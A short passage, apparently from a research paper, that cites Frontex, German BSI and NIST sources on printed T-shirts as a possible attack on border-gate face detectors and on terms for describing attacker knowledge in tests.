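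According to Ibsen and colleagues, a 2021 guide by the EU border agency Frontex and a 2023 draft guideline by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security identify printed T-shirts as a possible way to attack a border gate. The 2025 NIST report cited earlier for its definition of a white-box attack classifies attacks and countermeasures. Testers can use its terms to state what the simulated attacker knew, but it does not set out a procedure for testing face detectors.
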